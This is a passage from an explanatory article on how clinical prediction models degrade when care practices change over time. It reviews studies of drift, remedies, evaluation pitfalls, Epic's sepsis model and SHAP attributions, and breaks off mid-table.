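Guo and colleagues trained models with both approaches on patients from 2008–2016. For domain adaptation, they also used up to 1,500 records without outcomes. Neither approach produced more robust models than ordinary training on the same years did. Some versions did slightly better and others slightly worse. When the researchers chose λ using validation data, it tended to be so small that the methods barely differed from ordinary training, and larger values did not help.

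A variation on the lactate example shows why records without outcomes may not help. At first, 170 of every 1,000 patients had a lactate order: 80 of the 100 with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without. Suppose the hospital now finds 310 orders per 1,000 patients. At least two different changes could explain the increase.

| | Sepsis has become more common | Staff test more patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
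| Patients with sepsis | 300 | 100 |
| Orders for patients with sepsis | 240 | 80 |
| Orders for other patients | 70 | 230 |
| All orders | 310 | 310 |
| True risk with an order | 77% | 26% |

If the order is the only feature, nobody can tell these situations apart without the outcomes. The frozen model predicts 47% in both, which is much too low in one and much too high in the other. A method that makes old and new patients look alike would discard the order in both, even though the order is still as informative as before where sepsis has become more common. Guo and colleagues cite other work in which matching methods failed for this kind of reason, when the outcome rate or its association with the features had changed.

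Newer methods can depend on an equally strong assumption. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes ExtraCare, which splits the summary of a patient into a part that predicts the outcome and a part that identifies which population the patient came from. It links both parts to medical concepts so clinicians can inspect what the method keeps and what it sets aside. ExtraCare predicted more accurately than most earlier matching methods on two sets of health records. But its derivation assumes pure covariate shift, which does not hold in either column of the table above because the risk given an order has changed in both.

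### How far back should the training data go?

A simpler approach is to choose which years of data to train on. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a risk of about 10%, and has records of 100 recent patients and 2,000 older ones. The typical random error is about 3 percentage points with 100 patients and 0.7 points with 2,000. The older records still give the better estimate if the true risk has since moved by one point, but the recent records are better if it has moved by five.

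Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared training on all past data with training on only the four most recent periods. They used six sources of data, including American cancer registries going back to 1975, monthly COVID-19 records, records of liver transplant candidates, and chest X-rays. At each point in time, they trained models only on data available by then and tested them on every later period. They also trained models on a sample of the full history that was the same size as the recent window, to separate the benefit of more data from the harm of older data.

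Training on the full history was best in many cases, but for some sources a recent window was better. The usual test, which mixes patients from all years at random, overestimated how well models would do after deployment. Yet none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health accounted for time in its evaluation.

### A stable AUROC and seven beds a day

A model can lose useful accuracy even when its AUROC stays steady. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses what the triage nurse records to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted. They trained the model, which is built from many decision trees, on 133,814 visits to an emergency department near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits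 from 2018 to 2023.

| | Training period | Frozen model, 2018–2023 | Retrained every six months, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Average gap between predicted and observed rates | 1.2 points | 4.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Average daily error in beds | 0.04 | 7.4 | 4.0 |

The frozen model's AUROC stayed between 0.844 and 0.887 in every quarter, and its average was higher than in the training period. For a manager who has to find beds, how well the model ranks patients matters less than the bed error, which is the difference between the sum of a day's predicted risks and the actual number of admissions. The department saw about 208 patients a day and admitted about 62, so an error of 7.4 beds is roughly 12% of admissions.

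The frozen model had also fallen behind in how well it ranked patients. Retraining raised the AUROC by 0.018, to 0.893, which shows that a better model was possible by then. The ranking had looked stable only because the frozen model was being compared with its own past performance.

Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six. Even with retraining, the bed error grew over the six years, perhaps because each new version learned from all earlier visits, so recent changes counted for little. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. These results come from one hospital and a simulation, which is typical of the field. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, cites a 2024 finding that the evidence for automated retraining came largely from retrospective, simulated or synthetic data.

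### Polish intensive care: associations move, the model holds

Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, tested whether the factors associated with death in intensive care stay the same over time. Their registry covers 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, from 2010 to 2020, and used the same definitions throughout. About 43% of admissions ended in death in the unit.

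The researchers divided the admissions into five consecutive periods of equal size and examined 48 characteristics one at a time. For 22 of them, the association with death differed between periods. Patients with circulatory failure on admission had 3.0 times the odds of death of those without it in the first period, and 4.8 times in the last. High blood pressure was associated with slightly lower odds of death in the first period (odds ratio 0.85) and slightly higher odds in the last (1.12), though the 1.12 could be due to chance.

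They then fitted a model with 37 characteristics together and tested it each time on the next period, which they had not used to fit it. The last column below gives the AUROC in the same period for a model fitted on all five periods.

| Period tested | Fitted on earlier periods only | Fitted on all periods |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 – May 2013 | 0.759 | 0.767 |
| May 2013 – December 2014 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
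| December 2014 – November 2016 | 0.781 | 0.787 |
| November 2016 – January 2020 | 0.795 | 0.799 |

The model's performance was at most 0.008 worse because it had not been trained on data from the test period. The slope *b* stayed between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period, however, the model showed mainly level drift. The intercept *a* was −0.20, and the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die when 40.5% did. If the slope is taken as exactly 1, each patient's odds of death were about 18% lower than predicted, so a predicted risk of 50% meant a true risk of about 45%.

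Nearly half of the associations can change while the model still works, partly because the 22 associations were crude, meaning that the researchers compared patients with and without a characteristic and adjusted for nothing else. Crude associations change whenever the comparison group does. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients were admitted after cardiac arrest. Of these, 80% die, compared with 30% of the others, and high blood pressure doesn't affect the risk of death in either group. In the early years, staff record high blood pressure in 20% of the cardiac arrest patients, whose history they often don't know, and in 40% of the rest.

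Of the 360 patients with recorded high blood pressure, 128 die (36%), compared with 272 of the 640 without it (43%). High blood pressure therefore appears to protect patients, with an odds ratio of 0.75. Later, staff record it in 60% of both groups, and the odds ratio becomes 1. A model that includes cardiac arrest correctly gives high blood pressure a weight of zero in both periods.

Something like this probably happened in Silesia, where the share of patients with recorded high blood pressure rose from 37.5% to 61.1%. The number of units contributing data also fell, from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last. Half of the 22 changes disappeared when Liberski and colleagues adjusted for the unit, and only six remained after both that adjustment and one for the other recorded characteristics.

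Crude comparisons aren't the whole explanation, because 15 of the 37 associations still varied over time within the fitted model. But weights can change without making the total score much less accurate. Suppose two features each add 1.0 to a patient's log odds, and the right weights later become 1.3 and 0.7. The predictions are still correct for patients with both features or neither, but too low for patients with only the first and too high for patients with only the second. A slope near 1 therefore shows that the total score still works on average, though some individual weights may be wrong.

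The Polish model also faced an easier test than the Boston models. The researchers refitted it before each period, so its newest training data were never more than about three years old, and the registry recorded the same few dozen clinical facts throughout. The Boston networks went seven years or more without an update and used large numbers of codes for drugs, tests and procedures, any of which a hospital may change. Level drift seems to be the usual result when definitions are stable and models are fairly recent. The Polish data can't show what happens to a model after a decade without an update.

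### Models that learn from whole health records

One remedy is to train a large model on patients' histories before choosing an outcome to predict. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023), Guo, Steinberg and colleagues trained such models on the records of up to 1.8 million patients at Stanford. Each model processes a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs and procedures day by day and learns to predict the next day's codes. The researchers then stopped training the model and used its summary of each patient, a list of 800 numbers, as the input to an ordinary logistic regression.

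The pretrained model was compared with a logistic regression that used the recorded codes directly. Both were trained on patients admitted in 2009–2012 and tested on patients admitted up to 2021. For long hospital stays, the AUROC fell by an average of 1.3% with the pretrained model and 4.5% without it. For transfer to intensive care, by 2017–2021 it had fallen by 3.3% with the pretrained model and 8.0% without it. For readmission within 30 days, it fell more with the pretrained model (7.3%) than without it (4.4%).

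The researchers suggest that the way codes occur together in a patient's history is more stable than the link between a single code and an outcome. That advantage could shrink if a hospital changes what a code means or when staff use it. Larger training sets gave better results, but they also included more recent years, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from size.

Calibration results were mixed, and in some later tests calibration was worse than with the simple model. This weakens the case for pretraining as a remedy, since calibration is what most often fails. The 800 numbers also have no clinical meaning of their own, so a hospital that uses them cannot directly see which codes drive a prediction.

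*Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* describes CLMBR-T-Base, a newer pretrained model of the same kind with 141 million parameters, compared with 42 million in the largest version from 2023. It was trained on 2.57 million Stanford records and has outperformed models based on counts of codes on a variety of tasks. These gains don't show whether its accuracy declines more slowly over the years.

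### Preparing for the worst plausible future

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, propose a method called ADAPT that tries to prepare a model for changes that haven't happened yet. It starts by fitting a separate regression for each past year and for the current one, which gives a set of weights for each year. It then considers mixtures of these weights:

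future weights = *w*₁ × (weights of year 1) + … + *w*ₖ × (weights of the current year)

The shares *w* can't be negative and must add up to 1. ADAPT discards mixtures that predict poorly for held-out current patients. It then looks for the model with the smallest worst-case error across the remaining mixtures.

Suppose a diagnosis had a weight of 0.4 ten years ago and has a weight of 1.0 now. Mixtures of the two range from 0.4 to 1.0. If those below 0.7 do badly on current patients, ADAPT guards against a future weight between 0.7 and 1.0, but it offers no specific protection if a new treatment changes the weight to −0.2. Xiong and colleagues accept that unprecedented events, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

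ADAPT was tested on predicting suicide attempts within a year, using the records of mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham from 2005 to 2021. The table compares it with a regression trained on all years so far and with Maximin, an older, more cautious method that guards against every mixture, including those that no longer fit current patients. Each loss is the share of the AUROC above 0.5 that a method loses relative to a model trained in the same year as the test.

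| Method | AUROC in the training year | Loss after two years | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All years together | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin loses the least accuracy over eight years, but it starts so low that this is of little use. Applying the losses to these averages would give it an AUROC of about 0.72 after eight years, compared with about 0.79 for ADAPT. Maximin's conservative training lowers its AUROC by 0.085 in the training year. ADAPT had no such loss, and it was also more accurate than a model trained on the current year alone (0.763) because it used information from earlier years. When the researchers applied the models to patients at Duke University's hospitals, ADAPT again lost only 2.6% after two years.

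These are the best results for any of the remedies here, but the study doesn't show whether ADAPT protects calibration. The researchers measured only AUROC, and they sampled 20 patients without a suicide attempt for each patient with one. Attempts were therefore far more common in the training data than in a clinic, so the model's output would need correcting before anyone could read it as a risk. All the methods also used diagnoses in broad groups, which softens the effect of the 2015 change in diagnosis codes, so ADAPT might not work as well with raw codes.

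### Choosing features with a causal graph

The methods described so far look for stable patterns in the data. Butler and colleagues prefer to have experts work out in advance which features a change will affect. They draw the process that produces the data as a graph, in which an arrow from one item to another means that changing the first would affect the second. They also add a "shift variable", drawn as a square, which labels the setting, such as a hospital or a period. Arrows from the square point to what differs between settings.

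Their dementia example, in which one clinic prescribes donepezil only in advanced cases and another at the first symptoms, has this graph:

```
S → D ← N → Y
        ↓
        B
```

N is brain degeneration, which nobody observes directly. It leads to severe dementia within two years (Y), makes a prescription more likely (D) and raises the level of a biomarker, the protein p-tau217 (B). S is the clinic's prescribing policy. Its only arrow points to D, so the policy affects how often patients get the drug and what a prescription indicates about their disease. Because S directly affects only D, the risk given the biomarker alone, P(Y|B), is the same in both clinics. Butler and colleagues recommend using the biomarker and leaving out the prescription.

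They don't measure how much this reduces accuracy, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients in each clinic will develop severe dementia. The biomarker is positive in 80% of those 300 and in 20% of the other 700. Both clinics give donepezil to 70% of the 300. The late-prescribing clinic gives it to only 10% of the 700, while the early-prescribing clinic gives it to 70% of them. Both models are trained on data from the late-prescribing clinic.

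| | Late-prescribing clinic | Early-prescribing clinic |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC with biomarker and prescription | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| AUROC with biomarker alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cases predicted with biomarker and prescription | 300 | 479 |
| Cases predicted with biomarker alone | 300 | 300 |

Leaving out the prescription lowers AUROC by 0.10 where the model was trained and raises it by 0.13 in the other clinic. Which model ranks patients better depends on how much practice differs between clinics. With these numbers, it is the model that uses the prescription, unless a clinic gives the drug to more than about 37% of the patients who won't develop severe dementia. Butler and colleagues likewise say it may be reasonable to keep an unstable feature if the drop in performance would be small. A hospital that already has data from the new clinic can also keep the prescription and reweight the training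 data to match the new policy.

Which features count as stable depends on the graph. If donepezil slowed the decline itself, the graph would need an arrow from D to Y. If the clinics measured the biomarker with different equipment, it would need an arrow from S to B, and neither feature would be stable. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete.

Earlier results are mixed on whether removing suspect features helps. Removing the diagnosis codes from Yang, Karstens and colleagues' sepsis network barely reduced its accuracy at first and made that accuracy hold up far better over time. But in the comparison of weekday and weekend patients, the model that ignored testing patterns did worse than DeepJoint, which used them. Before deployment, a developer can measure how much accuracy a model loses without a feature, but the benefit of removing it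 depends on how much practice changes afterwards.

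## Why does the failure go unnoticed?

A failing model can go unnoticed for years because most of what a hospital sees day to day looks the same whether or not the predictions are right. The software keeps running, the scores stay in their usual range, and the published test results still look good. Patients' outcomes could reveal the failure, but they arrive late and depend partly on what staff did in the meantime.

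### No error message, and scores that look normal

Software raises an error when a value has the wrong format, but not when a valid value, such as a lactate order, has come to mean something else. Missing values may not cause an error either. In Boston, when heart rates were no longer available to models under the old code, software automatically filled in the missing values.

Staff at the bedside may not notice either. Most sepsis alerts are false even when a model works as intended, so one more false alarm doesn't stand out. If a nurse sees ten alerts a week and the positive predictive value falls from 13% to 10%, correct alerts fall from 1.3 a week to 1. In Boston's intensive care units, Guo and colleagues measured a loss over about a decade of one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients. Missed cases are especially hard to spot because no alert appears, and the staff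 who later find the sepsis have little reason to look up the earlier score.

Still, Davis and colleagues point out that users may notice a failing tool before any performance monitor does. This is most likely when the number of alerts changes suddenly.

### Why inputs and scores cannot reveal every change

A hospital can't catch a failure by watching the model's inputs and scores, which are available immediately, if only the risk given the inputs, P(Y|X), has changed. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the features of this month's patients, f the frozen model, and T whatever the hospital calculates from the features and scores, such as the average predicted risk.

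1. The scores f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ) depend only on the features, so T also depends only on the features.
2. P(X) is the same as before, so the features of a month's patients have the same distribution as before.
3. T therefore has the same distribution as before, and so the same chance of crossing any alarm limit.

If the check gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months, it will also give an alarm in 5% of months after the change, however large the change is. More patients or a different formula for T would not help. To detect the change, the hospital needs outcomes or other information that isn't in X, such as news that treatment has changed.

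In the earlier treatment example, deaths fell from 270 to 165 per 1,000 when the share of patients who received treatment rose from 20% to 90%. If treatment is not one of the model's features, the patients' data look the same in both periods, so the model predicts 270 deaths per 1,000 in both.

Most real changes also affect the inputs. The lactate protocol raised orders from 170 to 635 per 1,000 patients, which any check on inputs would catch. But a change in the inputs doesn't show whether the predictions have become wrong, because the same rise in orders could come from more sepsis or from more testing.

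### Confident predictions from old data

A confidence score doesn't reveal the failure, because it usually comes from the same model and historical records as the prediction. In the lactate example, 80 of the 170 patients with an order had sepsis, so the model's estimate is 47%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 55%. After the protocol, the true risk is 15%, far below that interval.

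The interval describes how much the estimate would vary between samples of patients from the same period, so it does not account for a change in care. With 100 times as many old records, the interval would narrow to between 46% and 48%, but the estimate would still be outdated. Checking whether several models agree has the same weakness if they are all trained on the same records.

Filters for unfamiliar patients, such as COMPOSER's, are not designed to catch this failure. A patient with a routine lactate order and ordinary vital signs may closely resemble patients in the training data, so a filter might not set the case aside. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had no such filter. According to Kamran and colleagues, it gave only a single risk estimate, with no measure of uncertainty.

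### Tests that mix the years

Developers often test a model on a random share of their records from the same years as the training data, which hides changes over time.

Suppose a developer has four years of records from before the lactate protocol and one year from after it, with 1,000 patients in each year. Of the 1,315 patients with a lactate order, 415 have sepsis, so the model assigns a risk of 32% to patients with an order and 2.3% to patients without one. In a test set drawn at random from these five years, both risks are correct on average and the AUROC is 0.815. In the sixth year, with the protocol still in place, the AUROC is 0.675 and the model predicts about 209 cases of sepsis when there are 100. The developer would have found the problem by testing on the fifth year alone.

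Random splits also hide differences between hospitals. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a neural network on American intensive-care records. Its AUROC was 0.84 on a random held-out 20% of those records but 0.67 on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin. When thresholds were set to catch 80% of sepsis cases, the model raised 0.25 alarms an hour for patients without sepsis in the American data and 0.55 in Berlin. Part of the gap may arise because the Berlin records lacked bacterial test results, so the researchers had to infer infection from antibiotic treatment alone.

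### Averages that hide errors

People often quote only a model's AUROC, but a hospital that tracked nothing else would have seen nothing wrong with EuroSCORE when it predicted 2.7 deaths for every actual death. Performance measures can also move in opposite directions. During COVID-19, average precision, which tends to rise as an outcome becomes more common, went up while AUROC fell.

Davis and colleagues warn that the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, a simple check on calibration, may hide drift within clinically important ranges of risk. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a 10% risk and another 500 a 30% risk, so it predicts 200 events in total. If the true risk is now 20% in both groups, 200 events still occur and the ratio is 1.0. But the first group's risk is twice as high as predicted, and the model's predictions no longer distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

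Overall figures can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. Tuttle and colleagues found an overall AUROC of 0.86 for the second version of Epic's model when they counted each patient once, but only 0.75 among patients over 69. That group had more than half the sepsis cases (550 of 1,049) and, by the study's figures, about 2,300 of the 3,800 false alarms. The overall AUROC is higher partly because it also includes comparisons between older patients with sepsis and younger patients without it, and those pairs are easy to rank.

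A model can become less accurate for one group of patients over time without a noticeable change in its overall results. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths a year, ten of them among dialysis patients. If deaths among dialysis patients double while other deaths stay the same, the total rises to 110. A yearly count of about 100 varies by roughly ten through chance alone, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Counting dialysis patients separately would show 20 deaths instead of the expected ten, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

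### Outcomes that arrive late or change with care

A hospital can't fully check a prediction of severe dementia within two years until two years have passed. A model may predict sepsis only hours ahead, but some definitions require several days of antibiotics before a patient counts as a case.

The outcomes can also be hard to interpret once they arrive. Davis and colleagues followed LACE+, a Canadian model that predicts readmission within 30 days, at Vanderbilt from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions showed no clear trend for two and a half years, but may have started to fall in the last year. A fall could mean that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions, or that the model had started to predict too many. The records also missed patients who were readmitted to a different hospital.

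Alerts can also affect the outcome. A model may look wrong because staff acted on its warning and prevented the event, as in the feedback loops described earlier. With sepsis, an alert can also make the model look right. The usual research definition, Sepsis-3, counts a patient as infected only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help turn the patient into a recorded case.

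Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results for the second version of Epic's sepsis model may have been inflated because staff could see its alerts during the study. They found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the model was introduced, and an older model had already been raising alerts at the same hospitals. These facts make a large distortion less likely but don't rule it out.

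### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Yang and colleagues, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside study of 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan found 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

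Kamran and colleagues showed how much the timing matters. They evaluated the model on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they took the model's highest score up to a cutoff point, which they varied. An alert required a score of at least 6 out of 100.

| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Share of sepsis cases caught |
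|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before the first sign of planned treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from after the patient had developed sepsis, so it is a poor measure of prediction. The second row is the usual evaluation. For the third, the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They took such an order as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, and it came before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 85% of sepsis cases. On these earlier scores, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

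The drop in the AUROC of Epic's model from 0.62 to 0.47 fits with orders reflecting clinicians' suspicion, but suspicion doesn't explain all of it. Earlier predictions are harder, and the model has less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 was smaller than the 0.15 drop for Epic's model, which suggests that Epic's model depended more on what clinicians were doing.

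The difference between those losses is an imprecise measure of that dependence because, as Yang and colleagues point out, an earlier cutoff also changes which patients and predictions the evaluation includes and how common the outcome is among them. A clinician may also have been worried before placing any order. Conversely, if a hospital introduced routine lactate tests on arrival, this method would discard nearly all the scores for patients whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis. Yang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to treat routine orders and repeating the analysis with other signs of recognition.

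Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.53 for scores before the first blood culture order and 0.61 for scores before the first order for fluids. Clinicians may order a blood culture when they already strongly suspect sepsis, which could explain why the model did so much worse before that point.

Evaluating a model on predictions made before clinicians recognize the condition also gives a rough indication of how it might perform if ordering habits change. A model that performs well only after clinicians have placed orders could lose much of its accuracy when those orders become routine, and the usual AUROC does not measure this risk.

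### The second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients before using it. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters (emergency visits and admissions) in four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. For each system, the table uses the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last two columns give the number of alerts staff would have to check to find one patient whose sepsis began within the stated time.

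| Health system | AUROC before sepsis | AUROC before clinicians' recognition | Positive predictive value per encounter | Alerts per case within 4 hours | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 69 | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 60 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 24 | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 43 | 21 |

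The first version, which kept running in the background at the same sites, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The second version was better at every site and threshold.

The second version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when measured before clinicians recognized sepsis, which Wong and colleagues defined as the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For the cases it caught, the median warning before recognition ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan. This is good evidence that the model doesn't merely repeat what clinicians have already written down. The second version's 0.80 to 0.90 is not directly comparable with the first version's 0.47 because the two studies defined both sepsis and recognition differently.

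The evaluation also left out some difficult cases. It excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of care without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour until the patient has one. These patients, who had no reliable score before their sepsis began, made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan.

An alert before the formal onset of sepsis can still come too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started them seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The second version's median warning before that point was 1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2 hours at MetroHealth. Eight written cases are a small sample, and clinicians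 reading a case may be more alert than those on a busy ward. But the survey is a good reason to measure warning time against clinicians' actions as well as a definition.

Even with the better model, most alerts are false. Alerts were most frequent right after admission. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but that the positive predictive value would stay low.

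### Counting patients or counting predictions

The table's positive predictive values of 13% to 26% count each encounter once. They are compatible with the 2% to 4% that Wong and colleagues found when they counted every score and checked whether sepsis began within four hours.

Suppose five patients trigger alerts and one later develops sepsis. Each patient has ten hourly readings above the threshold, and two of the septic patient's ten fall within the eight hours before onset. If the hospital counts patients, one alert in five is correct, or 20%. If it counts readings and requires sepsis within eight hours, two in 50 are correct, or 4%.

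The time limit for counting an alert as correct can, by itself, greatly change a model's measured performance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the first version at two emergency departments in Houston in 2023. The model raised alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of these, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, 2,253 of the patients with alerts (31.4%) had sepsis. But in half of those cases the alert came after the sepsis had begun, so the higher figure includes many alerts that predicted nothing.

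The AUROC can also differ depending on whether it is calculated per patient or per prediction. Tuttle and colleagues found values of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction at three Boston-area hospitals that had not adjusted the model's second version to their own patients. They explain that the per-patient method treats patients with and without sepsis differently. For patients with sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. For the others, it used the highest score of the whole stay. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm.

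Do and colleagues found that length of stay lowered the measured AUROC of a sepsis model in Berlin's intensive care units. Patients without sepsis had more hours of scores than patients with sepsis had before onset, which gave them more chances of a high score by luck. When the researchers matched the lengths of the records, the AUROC based on each patient's highest score rose by 0.08. A hospital that starts discharging patients earlier could therefore see its measured AUROC change even if the model works as before, and this could hide a real decline in the model's performance.

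Silencing alerts can also reduce performance in a way that an evaluation of the scores alone would miss. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often triggered an early false alarm, which then suppressed the correctly timed alert.

### What the Epic studies say about change over time

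The fall from Epic's 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 doesn't show that the model decayed, because the two results came from different hospitals and used different definitions of sepsis, and neither includes an earlier result from Michigan for comparison. Kamran and colleagues' results concern when in a patient's stay the model makes its predictions, and the comparison of the two versions concerns the model's design. Wong and colleagues collected their data immediately after each health system had adjusted and introduced the second version, so their figures can serve as a baseline for later comparisons but can't show how long the performance lasts.

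The studies show that a model can perform poorly at a hospital while its software runs normally and its developer's figures look good, and that such a model can stay in use for a long time. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version of Epic's model, according to the company's own count.

The clearest evidence of a change over time is in the number of alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the first version's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can explain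 why a larger share of patients triggered alerts, but not why the total number of alerts rose.

The researchers did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Even correct alerts may have been of little use, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

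## What does a feature attribution tell a clinician once care has changed?

A feature attribution shows a clinician which facts about a patient moved the model's prediction away from its average for a reference group, but not whether those facts still predict the disease. If care changes and the model isn't updated, its attributions can stay the same and look plausible even though its risk estimates are now wrong. Attributions can also mislead when care hasn't changed.

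### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In a prediction model, the features are the participants, and they divide the difference between the patient's prediction and the average one. The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

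The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, including the empty set.

- p is the total number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S.
- v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S have this patient's values and the other features have values from the reference patients.
- v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is the change in that average when the software also fills in this patient's value of j.
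- The factor in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

Suppose a model estimates the risk of sepsis from whether a patient is on antibiotics and whether they have a fever. It predicts 20% for anyone on antibiotics, 50% for patients with a fever who aren't on antibiotics, and 10% for patients with neither. The four combinations are equally common among the reference patients, so the average prediction is 25%. The prediction to explain is for a patient who is on antibiotics and has no fever.

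| | Effect of "on antibiotics" | Effect of "no fever" |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics revealed first | 25% to 20%, or −5 | 20% to 20%, or 0 |
| Fever revealed first | 15% to 20%, or +5 | 25% to 15%, or −10 |
| Shapley value (the average) | 0 | −5 |

The two values add up to −5 points, the difference between this patient's 20% and the average of 25%. Shapley values always add up in this way.

It is still odd that the missing fever gets all the credit and the antibiotics get none, when the model gives this patient 20% with or without a fever. *Explainability is Not a Game* constructs small decision trees with the same problem. It uses exact calculations, so approximation error can't be the cause, and it concludes that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. The values can be defended as a measure of how far each fact moves the prediction on average as the facts come in,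 but a doctor who sees "no fever" at the top of a list will probably assume that a fever would have changed the result.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula becomes much simpler, as Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, note:

φⱼ = aⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

Here aⱼ is the model's weight for the feature, xⱼ is the patient's value and μⱼ is the average value among the reference patients. In logistic regression, the weights are on the log-odds scale, so these attributions are too.

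Suppose each year of age adds 0.05 to the log odds of death. For a 60-year-old, age contributes +0.5 if the reference patients' average age is 50. If the hospital takes over a geriatric service and that average rises to 70, age contributes −0.5. The patient's predicted risk does not change, but age now appears to lower it.

### Why the explanation can stay the same when the risk changes

A Shapley value is calculated from the model, the patient's features and the reference distribution. Outcomes affect it only through the model's training, so if the model is frozen and only P(Y|X) changes, every patient gets the same explanation as before. In the earlier treatment example, if treatment were not among the model's features, the attributions would stay the same even after wider treatment had reduced deaths.

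Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, illustrates this limit with two linear models. Both have the same inputs, but the effects of two features on the outcome are swapped in the second. The attributions differ only because the second model learned from the new outcomes. A hospital with only the old model and new patients' features can't make this comparison, although attributions may still help detect other kinds of change.

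### The lactate order, explained three ways

The frozen model in the lactate example uses only one feature, whether staff ordered a lactate test. That feature's attribution is therefore the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for the reference patients, so it changes with the choice of reference patients.

| Comparison | Risk with an order | Average risk | Difference |
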